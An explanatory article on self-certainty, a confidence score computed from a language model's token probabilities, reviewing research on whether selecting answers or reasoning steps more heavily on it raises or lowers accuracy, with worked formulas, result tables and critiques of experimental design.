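# Over-optimising a language model's own confidence: why selecting harder on self-certainty can make its reasoning worse

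## How self-certainty is computed and how answers are selected with it

At each point in its writing, a language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and software draws one continuation from those probabilities. Self-certainty is a score that measures how far the model's probabilities were from an even spread over all possible continuations, and a high score counts as confidence. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced it so that a system could sample several answers to a question and keep the best one without needing a second model to judge them. The same three researchers later used it as a training reward in work with two colleagues, and another group has applied it to single steps of reasoning.

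Confidence serves here as a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal, a correct answer. Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard on a proxy that the proxy keeps rising while performance on the real goal falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

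### Tokens, distributions and steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of V tokens it can produce, where V is often 100,000 or more. Given a question and the text it has produced so far, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into V probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. Software samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same question usually produce different responses to select from.

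On hard questions, models write out their working before they answer. A reasoning step is one chunk of that working, and researchers choose where each chunk ends. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, end a step at a double line break and let it run from 5 to 300 tokens. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, split at punctuation, so their steps are closer to sentences.

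### From a distribution to a score

Self-certainty compares the model's distribution with total ignorance, the uniform distribution U in which every token has probability 1/V. The tool for the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions and takes that average under whichever distribution stands first. With U first and the model's distribution p second, it comes to

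KL(U ‖ p) = Σⱼ (1/V) · log[ (1/V) / p(j) ] = −(1/V) · Σⱼ log[ V · p(j) ]

where the sum runs over all V tokens. If p is itself uniform, every V · p(j) equals 1, the logarithms vanish and the score is zero. There is no ceiling. As any single probability approaches zero, its logarithm runs off towards minus infinity and pulls the score up with it.

That is the value at one position. For a text of n tokens, Kang and colleagues take the average over positions, with pᵢ as the distribution at position i:

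self-certainty = −(1/nV) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log[ V · pᵢ(j) ]

Dividing by n stops an answer from scoring higher just because it has more tokens. The V inside the logarithm only subtracts the constant log V, so leaving it out doesn't change how candidates from the same model rank, which is what matters for selection. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model has to find the total price of 16 glasses when a glass costs 5 dollars but every second one costs 60% of that. The correct answer, 64 dollars, scored 17.81. An answer of 12.50 dollars, reached by making each glass cheaper than the one before, scored 17.13.

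Many implementations include only the most probable tokens in the sum. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages −log p over the k most probable tokens at each position, and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with the top 20. Both papers still use the name self-certainty for the resulting average over a whole answer. By contrast, the full version gives every vocabulary entry equal weight. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 could plausibly come next, they carry one ten-thousandth of the total weight, and implausible tokens carry the rest.

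Two older measures use the same probabilities differently. Perplexity looks only at the tokens the model actually produced:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) )

Here yᵢ is the token at position i. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token it produced a probability of 1, and lower values mean more confidence. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens produced, not on how the remaining probability was divided among the alternatives.

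Entropy does use the whole distribution, but weights each logarithm by the token's own probability:

H(p) = −Σⱼ p(j) · log p(j)

A token with a probability near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the entropy, and low entropy means a concentrated distribution. Entropy is closely related to self-certainty, because swapping the two distributions in self-certainty's KL divergence gives KL(p ‖ U) = log V − H(p). In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) cite this difference in direction and self-certainty's weaker bias towards long answers as reasons for using it as a training reward. Kang and colleagues had found the weaker bias when they compared several confidence measures.

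### A four-token example

The direction of the divergence has odd consequences, which can be seen in a constructed example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The example uses natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats.

| Distribution | Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy | Perplexity of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Decisive | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
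| Decisive, with two tokens squeezed | 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.97 | 0.14 | 1.03 |

The split distribution divides nearly all its probability almost evenly between two tokens, yet it scores higher than the decisive one. In the split case, the values of −log p are about 0.69 and 0.70 for the two leading tokens and 6.91 for each of the two unlikely ones. They sum to 15.206. Dividing by 4 gives 3.801, and subtracting log 4, or 1.386, leaves a score of 2.415. In the decisive case, the favourite gives 0.03 and the three unlikely tokens give 4.61 each, for a score of 2.075. Nearly all the score comes from the tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

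In the last row, the favourite stays at 0.97, and the only change is that two of the other tokens drop from 0.01 to 0.001 while the remaining one gains what they lose. Entropy barely changes, but self-certainty rises by 0.89, more than twice the gap between the split and the decisive distributions.

Self-certainty therefore rises when the model rules tokens out, which often, but not always, means that it is sure of one token. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) gives the usual reasoning for the top-k version: when nearly all the probability is on the leading candidate, the others have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms, so the score is high. But the score can also be high when the model has ruled out all but two tokens and gives them equal probability.

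A model can rule out almost every token and still be left with a wrong one. Certainty also varies with the kind of text. Across five models, Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than word-like text, and that the later pieces of a split word had higher certainty than its first piece. Once a model has produced the first half of a long word, there are few ways to finish it. These differences don't depend on whether the argument containing the text is sound.

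### The selection procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use the score. A system samples N complete answers independently, computes self-certainty for each, and then selects once, returning the answer with the highest value.

Majority voting needs no score. The system samples several complete answers, extracts the final result from each and returns the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do. Zhao and colleagues note that "majority" is a loose term, because the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. The method also requires answers that a program can match against each other. Numbers are easy to match, but in code generation every sample may be unique, so no answer would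 get more than one vote.

Step-level selection moves the choice inside the answer. In the version by Legrand and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. From the question and the text so far, sample k candidates for the next reasoning step (2, 4 or 8 in their main experiments).
2. Score each candidate by its average self-certainty over its own tokens.
3. Append the highest-scoring candidate to the text and discard the others.
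4. Repeat until the text contains a valid final answer or reaches 40 steps.

For a ten-step solution, best-of-8 and step-level selection with eight candidates each generate about eighty steps of text. Best-of-8 makes one choice, while step-level selection makes ten. After the first choice, step-level selection chooses only among continuations of the steps already selected, so a good step rejected at the third choice cannot be recovered.

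Beam search softens this by keeping several partial solutions. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) keep k partial solutions, extend each in k ways and retain the best k of the resulting k² candidates. With k = 4, they retain four of sixteen candidates. In this framework, best-of-N is a one-level beam search whose candidates are whole answers.

Any of these searches can use a score other than confidence. The main alternative is a process reward model (PRM), a separate model trained to score whether each reasoning step is correct. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained theirs without human labels. They continued solutions from each step and used the outcomes to estimate how promising the step was. Their beam search samples N opening steps, keeps the N/M with the highest PRM scores, and samples M continuations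 from each, which brings the total back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four steps each round. The search stops when the solutions end or after 40 rounds, and the final answer is the one whose solutions have the largest total PRM score. A variant called lookahead search runs each candidate a few steps further before scoring it, which takes more compute.

A process reward model (PRM) is also a proxy, and it must be trained separately and run at every step. Self-certainty takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities when it generates the text.

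### Three ways to select harder

"More selection" can mean choosing from more candidates each time, giving the score more weight relative to other evidence, or choosing at more steps. Each can vary independently, so we can infer little about the others from an experiment on one alone.

The most familiar way to select harder is to increase the number of candidates. Kang and colleagues go from 4 complete answers to 64, and Dalal and colleagues widen their beam from one path to four. Adding candidates to a pool can raise its top score but never lower it. Whether the top-scoring candidate is also more often correct depends on how well the score tracks correctness among answers to the same question.

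The weight given to the score matters when the score is combined with other evidence, usually votes. Fu and colleagues weight each answer's vote by its confidence, and they can also discard all but the most confident 10% or 90% of answers before the vote. Such weighting may have little effect. Zhou and colleagues imagine five responses to a question, four of which share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the correct response scores 2. The score ranks the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. Real self-certainty values tend to be much closer together. The votes for the two answers about the glasses would have had weights of 17.81 and 17.13, so they would have counted almost equally.

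Kang and colleagues therefore weight votes by rank. The answer with rank r among N casts

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

votes, and the exponent p sets how much the ranking counts. At p = 0 every answer has one vote and the rule is majority voting. As p grows the top-ranked answer drowns out the rest, until the rule is the same as best-of-N. Applied to the five responses above, the rule still elects the wrong answer at p = 1, by 10 votes to 5, and at p = 2, by 30 to 25. At p = 3 the correct response wins by 125 to 100. Had the confident response been the mistaken one, the same exponent would have overturned a correct majority.

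Kang and colleagues tested several values of the exponent p, which sets how much weight self-certainty gets, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They used 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Majority voting got 63.40% right. Accuracy rose to 64.10% at p = 1.2, fell to 60.02% at p = 2, and was 56.70% when self-certainty alone picked the answer.

Best-of-N selects only once, but step-level selection can be used at any number of steps, from none to all of them, because a system can choose among candidates for the opening steps and then let the model finish without further selection. Legrand and colleagues varied only the number of steps with selection, keeping 16 candidates at every choice.

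## The experiment in which selecting at every step lowered accuracy

Legrand and colleagues, four researchers at Aarhus University, wrote their March 2026 paper mainly to show that choosing reasoning steps by self-certainty raises accuracy. Most of their experiments select at every step, and most of those did raise accuracy. This experiment is a short follow-up in which they varied how many steps used selection, to see where in a solution the extra computation was worthwhile.

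### The main experiments

The experiment uses the step-level selection described above, with its limit of 40 steps per solution. To keep steps short, Legrand and colleagues ended a step at every double line break, including those after a colon or a closing bracket. A sentence that introduces an equation can therefore be one step and the equation the next. The model is also prompted to set out harder problems under numbered headings ("Step 1", "Step 2"), and the text under one heading may contain several of the algorithm's steps. The first three steps of a solution may therefore cover very little of it.

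Legrand and colleagues tested five small models from 2024: Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-Instruct with 1 and 3 billion. The models answered MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They answered the GSM8K problems in English and in a Danish translation.

Legrand and colleagues used two baselines. The first was greedy decoding, which writes a single answer by always taking the most probable next token. They ran it eight times per problem to estimate variability, with a limit of 1,500 tokens per answer. Strictly greedy runs would be nearly identical, so they presumably used some random sampling. The second baseline was majority voting over 2, 4 or 8 complete answers, which they compared with step-level selection from 2, 4 or 8 candidates.

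On MATH500, step-level selection did better than greedy decoding, even with two candidates per step, and accuracy tended to rise with more candidates. The comparison with majority voting is less clear. Legrand and colleagues write in the text that their method consistently matched or beat voting with similar compute, but in the graph's caption they claim this only for "several instances". Voting between two answers is also a weak baseline, because they either agree or tie, and with ties broken at random the vote is as accurate as a single sampled answer.

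Without selection, accuracy was substantially lower in Danish than in English, but selection raised it by about the same proportion in both languages. The largest gain was for the 1.5B Qwen model, which in one setting reached up to four times its greedy accuracy. A fourfold rise requires a greedy accuracy of 25% or less, so the model started from a low score.

### Restricting selection to the opening steps

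Legrand and colleagues had noticed that correct and incorrect solutions already differed in self-certainty near the start, which suggested using the whole sampling budget there. They tested this with the 3B Qwen model on 100 of the MATH500 problems. For the first k steps, they sampled 16 candidates per step, twice the largest number in the main experiments. After that, the model continued without selection.

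Accuracy rose and then fell as k grew. It peaked when selection covered only the first one to five steps, and was lower when it covered every step. Legrand and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which too much selection on confidence produces "brittle or degenerate reasoning paths".

The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't state them in the text, and its wording leaves the size of the decline unclear. Selection at every step "degraded performance", which could mean that accuracy fell below its peak or below the level with no selection at all. The caption suggests the milder reading, since it describes selection along the whole path as reducing the gain. That reading would also fit the main experiments, where selecting at every step was better than not selecting.

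The abstract and the caption both attribute "most" of the improvement to the early steps, which fits an inverted U less well than a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If selecting at every step really gave lower accuracy than selecting early, the early steps would account for more than all of the improvement from selecting at every step.

The values of k also differ between the methods section, which lists 0, 2, 3, 6 and 40, and the caption, which lists 1, 2, 5 and 40. The middle values differ by one, so the most likely explanation is that one list counts steps from zero. The curve would have the same shape either way, but its peak would shift by one step.

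A bigger problem is that the experiment tested no value of k between 6 and 40. In ordinary generations, Legrand and colleagues found that solutions of about 5 to 10 steps were the most likely to be correct. If a solution ends within six steps, selecting at the first six steps is the same as selecting at every step. For an eight-step solution, the two procedures differ by two choices. Any real difference between the two conditions must therefore come from the longer solutions, which are only some of the 100. Without intermediate values of k, we can't tell whether accuracy falls gradually or only in solutions that run to dozens of steps.

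Legrand and colleagues then ran all five models with 16 candidates for the first three steps only, and plotted the results beside the main MATH500 scores. For a ten-step solution, this version generates 55 steps of text (16 for each of the first three and one for each of the other seven), compared with 80 for eight candidates at every step and 160 for 16 at every step. They conclude that early selection gives most of the benefit with less computation.

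This follow-up doesn't show the inverted U on the other models, though. It compares 16 candidates at three steps with 2, 4 or 8 candidates at every step, so the number of candidates and the number of selected steps change together. Only the 3B Qwen model was also tested with 16 candidates at every step. For that model there is another limitation, because the 100 problems used to choose three steps are a fifth of MATH500.

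### How much the result can bear

With 100 problems, an accuracy near 50% or 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the conditions had used separate sets of problems, the difference between two accuracies would have a standard error of about 7 points, and a gap of less than 14 points could be due to chance.

The conditions used the same 100 problems, which helps the comparison, because only problems that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong carry information about the difference. Suppose there are 20 such problems. If early selection is right on 14 of them and selection at every step is right on the other 6, the gap in accuracy is 8 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. For a split of 15 to 5, a gap of 10 points, that probability is about 4%. A drop of a few points on this test would therefore be weak evidence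 of a real difference.

Several early settings did well, but the decline still depends on a single condition, selection at all 40 steps. Every early setting is compared with that same result, so one unlucky set of solutions there would make them all look better at once.

Because each larger value of k adds later steps, the experiment also can't separate the effect of selecting too often from the effect of selecting late. A control could select at three random steps, or at three late ones. If late selection is itself harmful, selecting at three late steps should give lower accuracy than selecting at three early ones. Position should matter less if the harm comes from the total amount of selection.

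A second useful control would draw 16 candidates at every step and keep one at random. This should give the same accuracy as ordinary sampling, because picking one of 16 samples at random is equivalent to drawing a single sample. Any shortfall would come from other parts of the procedure, such as limits on step or solution length.

The 40-step limit deserves that kind of check. Legrand and colleagues apply it in all their experiments, but they don't explain how the model continues after step k. If the model still writes one step at a time, the limit applies equally to every condition. If it finishes the solution in one pass, as in the greedy baseline, selection at every step may be the only condition with a 40-step limit. The limit could easily matter, because a solution whose steps average fewer than 37.5 tokens reaches 40 steps before it would reach the baseline's limit of 1,500 tokens.

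A step limit could hurt one condition more than another even if it is the same for all of them. If selection favours short, confident steps that make little progress, more solutions will run out of steps before they reach an answer. Some of the lost accuracy would then be due to the limit, and raising it might restore that accuracy. The number of unfinished solutions in each condition would show how much this matters, but Legrand and colleagues don't report it. The limit can't be severely harmful in general, since the main experiments had it too and still showed gains.

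The "degenerate reasoning paths" are a hypothesis about why accuracy fell. Legrand and colleagues print no solution that selection at every step spoiled, and they don't measure repetition, filler or early stopping in the condition that did worse. Comparing a few dozen of the failed solutions with their successful counterparts would do much to test the hypothesis. Legrand and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, and the code would also settle the question of the step limit.

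### Related tests on larger and reasoning-trained models

The closest comparison on larger models is in *MUR* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It compared selection at every step with selection only at steps where the model was unusually uncertain. It is not a replication, because it uses different selection scores and doesn't restrict selection to the opening steps.

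Their rule keeps a running average of the logarithm of each step's perplexity, giving 90% of the weight to the previous average and 10% to the new step. When a step's perplexity exceeds the running level by more than about 11%, the system spends extra computation on that step. Otherwise it keeps what the model wrote. The models averaged between 4.4 and 6.5 steps per problem, and the rule selected fewer than one of those steps on average.

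φ-Decoding, one of the selection methods tested, chooses among candidate steps by looking ahead at how each might continue, and it needs no outside judge. The table gives its average accuracy (%) over MATH500, two years of the AIME mathematics contest and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | No selection | Every step | Uncertain steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.74 | 30.06 | 31.72 |
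| Qwen3-4B | 39.96 | 40.44 | 41.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.56 | 44.77 | 48.23 |

Selecting at fewer steps did best on all three models. Selecting at every step was slightly worse than no selection on the smallest model and slightly better on the other two. On MATH500 alone, it lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the 8B model's by 2.8. With guided search, another form of step-level selection, choosing at every step beat no selection on all three models, and choosing only at uncertain steps did better still. Selecting less often therefore helped in a second set of experiments too, but the harm from selecting at every step was much less consistent.

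Unlike Legrand and colleagues, Yan and colleagues also ran a control that applied the extra computation to randomly chosen steps, as many as the uncertainty rule had picked. Averaged over three methods, one of which revises steps after criticism instead of choosing among candidates, the uncertainty rule was 1.72 points more accurate than random choice and 1.53 points more accurate than applying the computation at every step. Random choice was therefore about 0.2 points less accurate than using every step. Making fewer selections did not raise accuracy by itself, which counts against the simplest version of the over-optimisation explanation. It hardly lowered accuracy either, so most of the extra computation at the other steps was wasted.

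The uncertainty rule may also partly favour early steps. In Yan and colleagues' formula, the running average starts at zero and takes time to catch up, which makes the first steps easier to flag. If every step had a value of 0.3, a perplexity of about 1.35, the rule would flag the first ten steps and none after them. Their result is therefore compatible with an advantage for early selection, but it can't isolate one.

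Models trained to write long chains of reasoning are a different case, since they often revise earlier work. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that choosing only among opening passages could match the accuracy of voting over 64 full solutions with up to 70% less computation. However, they used a process reward model to choose and did not test selection at every step.

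Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, selected on confidence at every step. They used two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their score for each step combines the average log-probability of its tokens with a bonus for words that have not yet appeared. In the standard setting, the system builds 16 separate solutions, choosing between two candidates at each step for up to 200 steps, and then takes a vote weighted by confidence.

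On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 1.5B model averaged 58.9% over four runs, against 52.2% for majority voting over 32 ordinary solutions. Much of that lead came from extra training that made the model's confidence a better guide to correctness. Without that training, the model scored 54.5%, a lead of less than one problem. The 7B model did not improve on majority voting, scoring 71.7% against 72.2%. Selecting at every step evidently doesn't have to ruin a long solution, at least with two candidates per choice and a bonus that discourages repetition. The system also halts a solution when the text becomes too repetitive, which gives some protection against the kind of path that Legrand and colleagues suspect.

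The 1.5B model did much worse with more candidates per step, scoring 47.0% with four and 44.0% with eight. This decline resembles the one in the Danish experiment, but here the number of separate solutions left to vote also fell, from 16 to 8 and then to 4, because Ghasemabadi and colleagues kept the total number of paths at 32. They attribute the decline to the loss of variety among the solutions. Testing whether harder selection also contributed would have required keeping 16 solutions and generating the additional candidates.

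## The case for selecting on confidence

Most experiments that select on confidence find that it improves accuracy, though selecting at every step may have lowered it for the 3B Qwen model. Researchers who favour the method argue that a model's probabilities differ between its right and wrong answers, so selecting on a good summary of them should keep improving accuracy as the model produces more answers. Most of their evidence comes from scoring whole answers after the model has finished them.

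### Whether confidence tracks correctness

A confidence score can predict accuracy across questions and still be useless for selecting among answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. If the model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, its scores match its accuracy perfectly. But all its answers to any one question have the same score, so the scores can't help to choose between them.

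They therefore took pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and measured how often the correct one had the higher confidence. Chance would give 50%. Across nine open models and four benchmarks, the best measure was P(True), at 62.3%. It requires a short extra prompt, in response to which the model rates its finished answer as 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it gives to 1. The inverse of perplexity reached 59.0%, and a written rating from 0 to 100 reached 56.1%.

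Self-certainty does about as well on newer models. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models and found that the correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 61.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 52.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, to 67.2% for Qwen3-8B. When they compared questions, the one the model answered correctly more often had the higher average certainty 73.3% of the time. Confidence is therefore better at predicting which questions a model tends to get right than which of its answers to a given question is correct.

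Some evidence also suggests that confidence tracks the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 answers for Taubenfeld and colleagues without knowing the confidence scores. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence answers and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Calculations were missing from 22% of the low-confidence answers and 2% of the high-confidence ones. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model check reasoning on graduate-level science questions. Answers that won many votes often rested on faulty reasoning, even when the answers were right. The reasoning had fewer errors when the answering model also gave the reasoning itself a high P(True).

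Kang and colleagues suggest that an average over a whole answer can reveal a single early mistake because the mistake lowers the model's confidence in everything it writes afterwards. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation contains a mistake in its first step, and self-certainty stays lower over the later steps even though their calculations are correct. Those steps had similar perplexity to the later steps of a correct solution.

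### Choosing one answer from a larger pool

The main evidence that selecting on self-certainty keeps improving results as the number of answers grows comes from LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after the model under test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and picked the most confident from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, repeating the experiment five times. They compared self-certainty with perplexity, entropy and two other measures of how concentrated the probabilities are. Only self-certainty kept improving results up to 32 and 64 answers, while the other measures levelled off or declined after 16.

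Kang and colleagues connect this to answer length. On the same benchmark, every other measure gave higher scores to longer answers, while self-certainty was nearly independent of length. This matters more in a larger pool, which is likely to include some very long answers that a biased measure would score too highly. However, Kang and colleagues removed responses without a recognisable final answer before selecting, so some of the worst candidates were already gone.

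Selecting on confidence also improved accuracy on MATH, from 49.08% when taking the first usable answer to 54.63% when picking the most confident of 8. Picking from 64 raised it further, to 56.70%, though most of the gain came from the first 8 answers. In a single run on mid-level MATH problems, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from 83.29% with 4 answers to 84.08% with 64.

Majority voting did better than self-certainty with the same answers, and its lead on MATH grew from 4.0 points with 8 answers to 6.7 with 64. On the R1-trained model, the lead grew from 0.4 points to 3.5. Kang and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their method. Accuracy with self-certainty still rose as the number of answers increased, so selecting from more answers did no harm in these tests.

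The case is stronger where voting is impossible, as in code generation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, picking the program the model was most confident in beat greedy decoding with both an 8B Llama model and a 32B Qwen coding model, and accuracy improved with more samples. With the Qwen model, it also beat universal self-consistency, in which the model reads its own answers and chooses the most consistent one.

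Other confidence measures show a similar pattern when used to pick a single answer. With P(True), Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the most confident answer was less accurate than a majority vote, by 1.9% in relative terms with 5 samples and by 4.5% with 10. Doubling the pool still improved the most confident answer a little, but voting gained far more from the extra samples. The most confident of 5 answers was about as accurate as a vote among 4.5 answers, and the most confident of 10 was about as accurate as a vote among 5.4. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used confidence that a model states in words, picking the most confident of 16 answers to trivia questions gave 77.75% accuracy, against 78.59% for majority voting.

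Jang and colleagues got a better result by combining P(True) for the reasoning with P(True) for the answer. Before any extra training, picking the highest-scoring of eight answers beat majority voting in six of eight comparisons across two models and four benchmarks. Most of the differences were under half a point, so the two methods performed about equally, but this shows that picking a single confident answer isn't always worse than majority voting.

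### Combining confidence with votes

Kang and colleagues call their rank-weighted vote with exponent p Borda voting. It lets confidence influence the result without deciding it alone. With eight answers and p = 0.5, the top-ranked answer counts as 2.8 votes and the lowest as 1. At p = 2, the top-ranked answer counts as 64 votes, nearly a third of the total. The table gives accuracy on MATH for two pool sizes.

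| Weight given to confidence | 8 answers (%) | 64 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (majority voting) | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| p = 0.3 | 59.04 | 63.60 |
| p = 0.5 | 59.08 | 63.71 |
| p = 0.7 | 59.04 | 63.85 |
| p = 1.2 | 58.86 | 64.10 |
| p = 2 | 57.94 | 60.02 |
| Most confident answer only | 54.63 | 56.70 |

For each pool size, accuracy first rises and then falls as p, the weight given to confidence, increases. This happens on the same benchmark and model for which picking the most confident answer kept improving as the pool grew. The best p rises from 0.5 with 8 answers to 1.2 with 64, and Kang and colleagues take this to mean that self-certainty needs to count for more in larger pools.

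Part of that shift may come from the arithmetic of voting. Unequal votes carry less information than the same number of equal ones. By the usual formula for a survey's effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, 8 answers at p = 1.2 are worth about 6 equal votes and 64 are worth about 45. Losing two votes out of 8 lowers accuracy more than losing 19 out of 64, because the first few votes add the most accuracy.

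The same calculation can't explain the drop at p = 2, where 64 answers still count as about 36 equal votes but accuracy is 60.02%, not much above what 8 equal votes achieve. The answers ranked highest for confidence must have shifted the vote towards wrong results. Kang and colleagues warn of responses with "spuriously high confidence scores", which a steep weighting would favour.

Accuracy fell much less on the other benchmarks, so how heavily the vote can weight confidence without losing accuracy depends on the task. On GSM8K with 64 answers, accuracy was 90.95% at p = 1.2 and 90.90% at p = 2. On CRUXEval, which asks for the output of short programs, accuracy was still rising at p = 2, where it reached 51.23%, compared with 50.42% for majority voting. Choosing only the most confident answer gave 45.83%, so accuracy must start to fall somewhere beyond p = 2.

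Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each answer's vote in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is the answer's confidence and T is a temperature. Suppose two answers have P(True) values of 0.9 and 0.8. The first vote counts 1.1 times as much as the second at T = 1, 2.7 times as much at T = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as much at T = 0.01. A high temperature therefore gives majority voting, and a very low one gives the most confident answer. They chose T for each model and confidence measure using a tenth of the data.

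With P(True) and a tuned temperature (T), weighted voting over 10 answers was as accurate as majority voting over 18.6, which is 46% fewer answers. At 10 answers, it was 1.1% more accurate than majority voting in relative terms. A badly chosen temperature can make weighted voting less accurate than majority voting. With written ratings from 0 to 100, T = 1 gives the ratings too much influence, because an answer rated ten points higher gets 22,000 times the weight. Accuracy then fell further below majority voting as the number of answers grew: 0.3% below with 5 answers, 1.4% with 10 and 2.6% with 30. Tuning T turned all three losses into small gains.

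Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight answers per question, and found that none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than majority voting after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain one in 98.5% of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

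These results conflict less than they seem to. When so few outcomes change, a test on a few hundred problems will usually miss a small gain, and Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 results to measure theirs. Althoubi also used different signals and did not test filtering out low-confidence answers. Still, the null result suggests the benefit may be small. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, weighting votes by stated confidence raised accuracy to 79.05%, less than half a percentage point above majority voting.

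### Looking for weak stretches and rising confidence

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore slide a 2,048-token window along each response and score the response by its least confident window. They also tried averaging the least confident tenth of windows, and measuring confidence only at the end of the response. With the lowest-window score, a system can stop a response while the model is still writing it, as soon as confidence drops too far. On AIME 2025, this cut the tokens generated by GPT-OSS-120B by 84.7%, with accuracy of 97.9% against 97.1% for majority voting.

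They then varied how many responses they kept for the vote. The table shows three of their twelve results for the lowest-window score, as accuracy in per cent. HMMT is a university-run mathematics tournament, and DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model and contest | All (plain vote) | Top 90% | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
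| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 64.4 |

Stronger filtering can therefore raise accuracy steadily, lower it steadily, or raise it only up to a point. The first two rows are especially informative because the models are closely related, the problems are the same and the plain votes are equally accurate. Over 20 combinations of model and contest, keeping the most confident 10% raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 8, with an average gain of 1.22 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where the model was confidently wrong. Keeping the most confident 90% was safer but gained only 0.17 points on average.

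Each contest has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-8B's drop of 4.7 points is about one and a half problems. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 draws from a large pool of responses, which reduces random variation from sampling but doesn't make up for having so few problems.

How confidence was summarised made a large difference in some cases. Keeping the top 10% of responses by average confidence, the top-k version of self-certainty, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 80.3%, while filtering by the lowest window gave 92.0%. Across 23 combinations, including a science benchmark, accuracy averaged 83.0% with plain voting, 83.9% when filtering on average confidence, 84.4% on the lowest window and 84.6% on the last tenth of the response. Filtering on the first tenth lowered it to 81.9%.

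Zhou and colleagues also found that the end of a response was the most useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 256 responses by the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth, and gave each response votes in proportion to its rank, as in Borda voting with p = 1. Average accuracy across five models was 78.71% with majority voting, 79.45% with the gap measured over the whole response and 79.71% with the gap measured over only the last 500 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B, for which confidence barely separated right from wrong, gained nothing. They did not vary the strength of the weighting.

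A high score at the end could simply belong to a response that was confident throughout. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, instead measure the change, subtracting average confidence over the first tenth of a response from average confidence over the last tenth. Correct responses tended to gain more confidence than incorrect ones. Their score is

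s = average confidence + β · (confidence at the end − confidence at the start)

where β sets the weight of the change. They average s over the responses that share an answer and multiply by the square root of the number of those responses. An answer with nine supporters then leads one with four by 3 to 2 instead of 9 to 4, which leaves more room for confidence to change the result.

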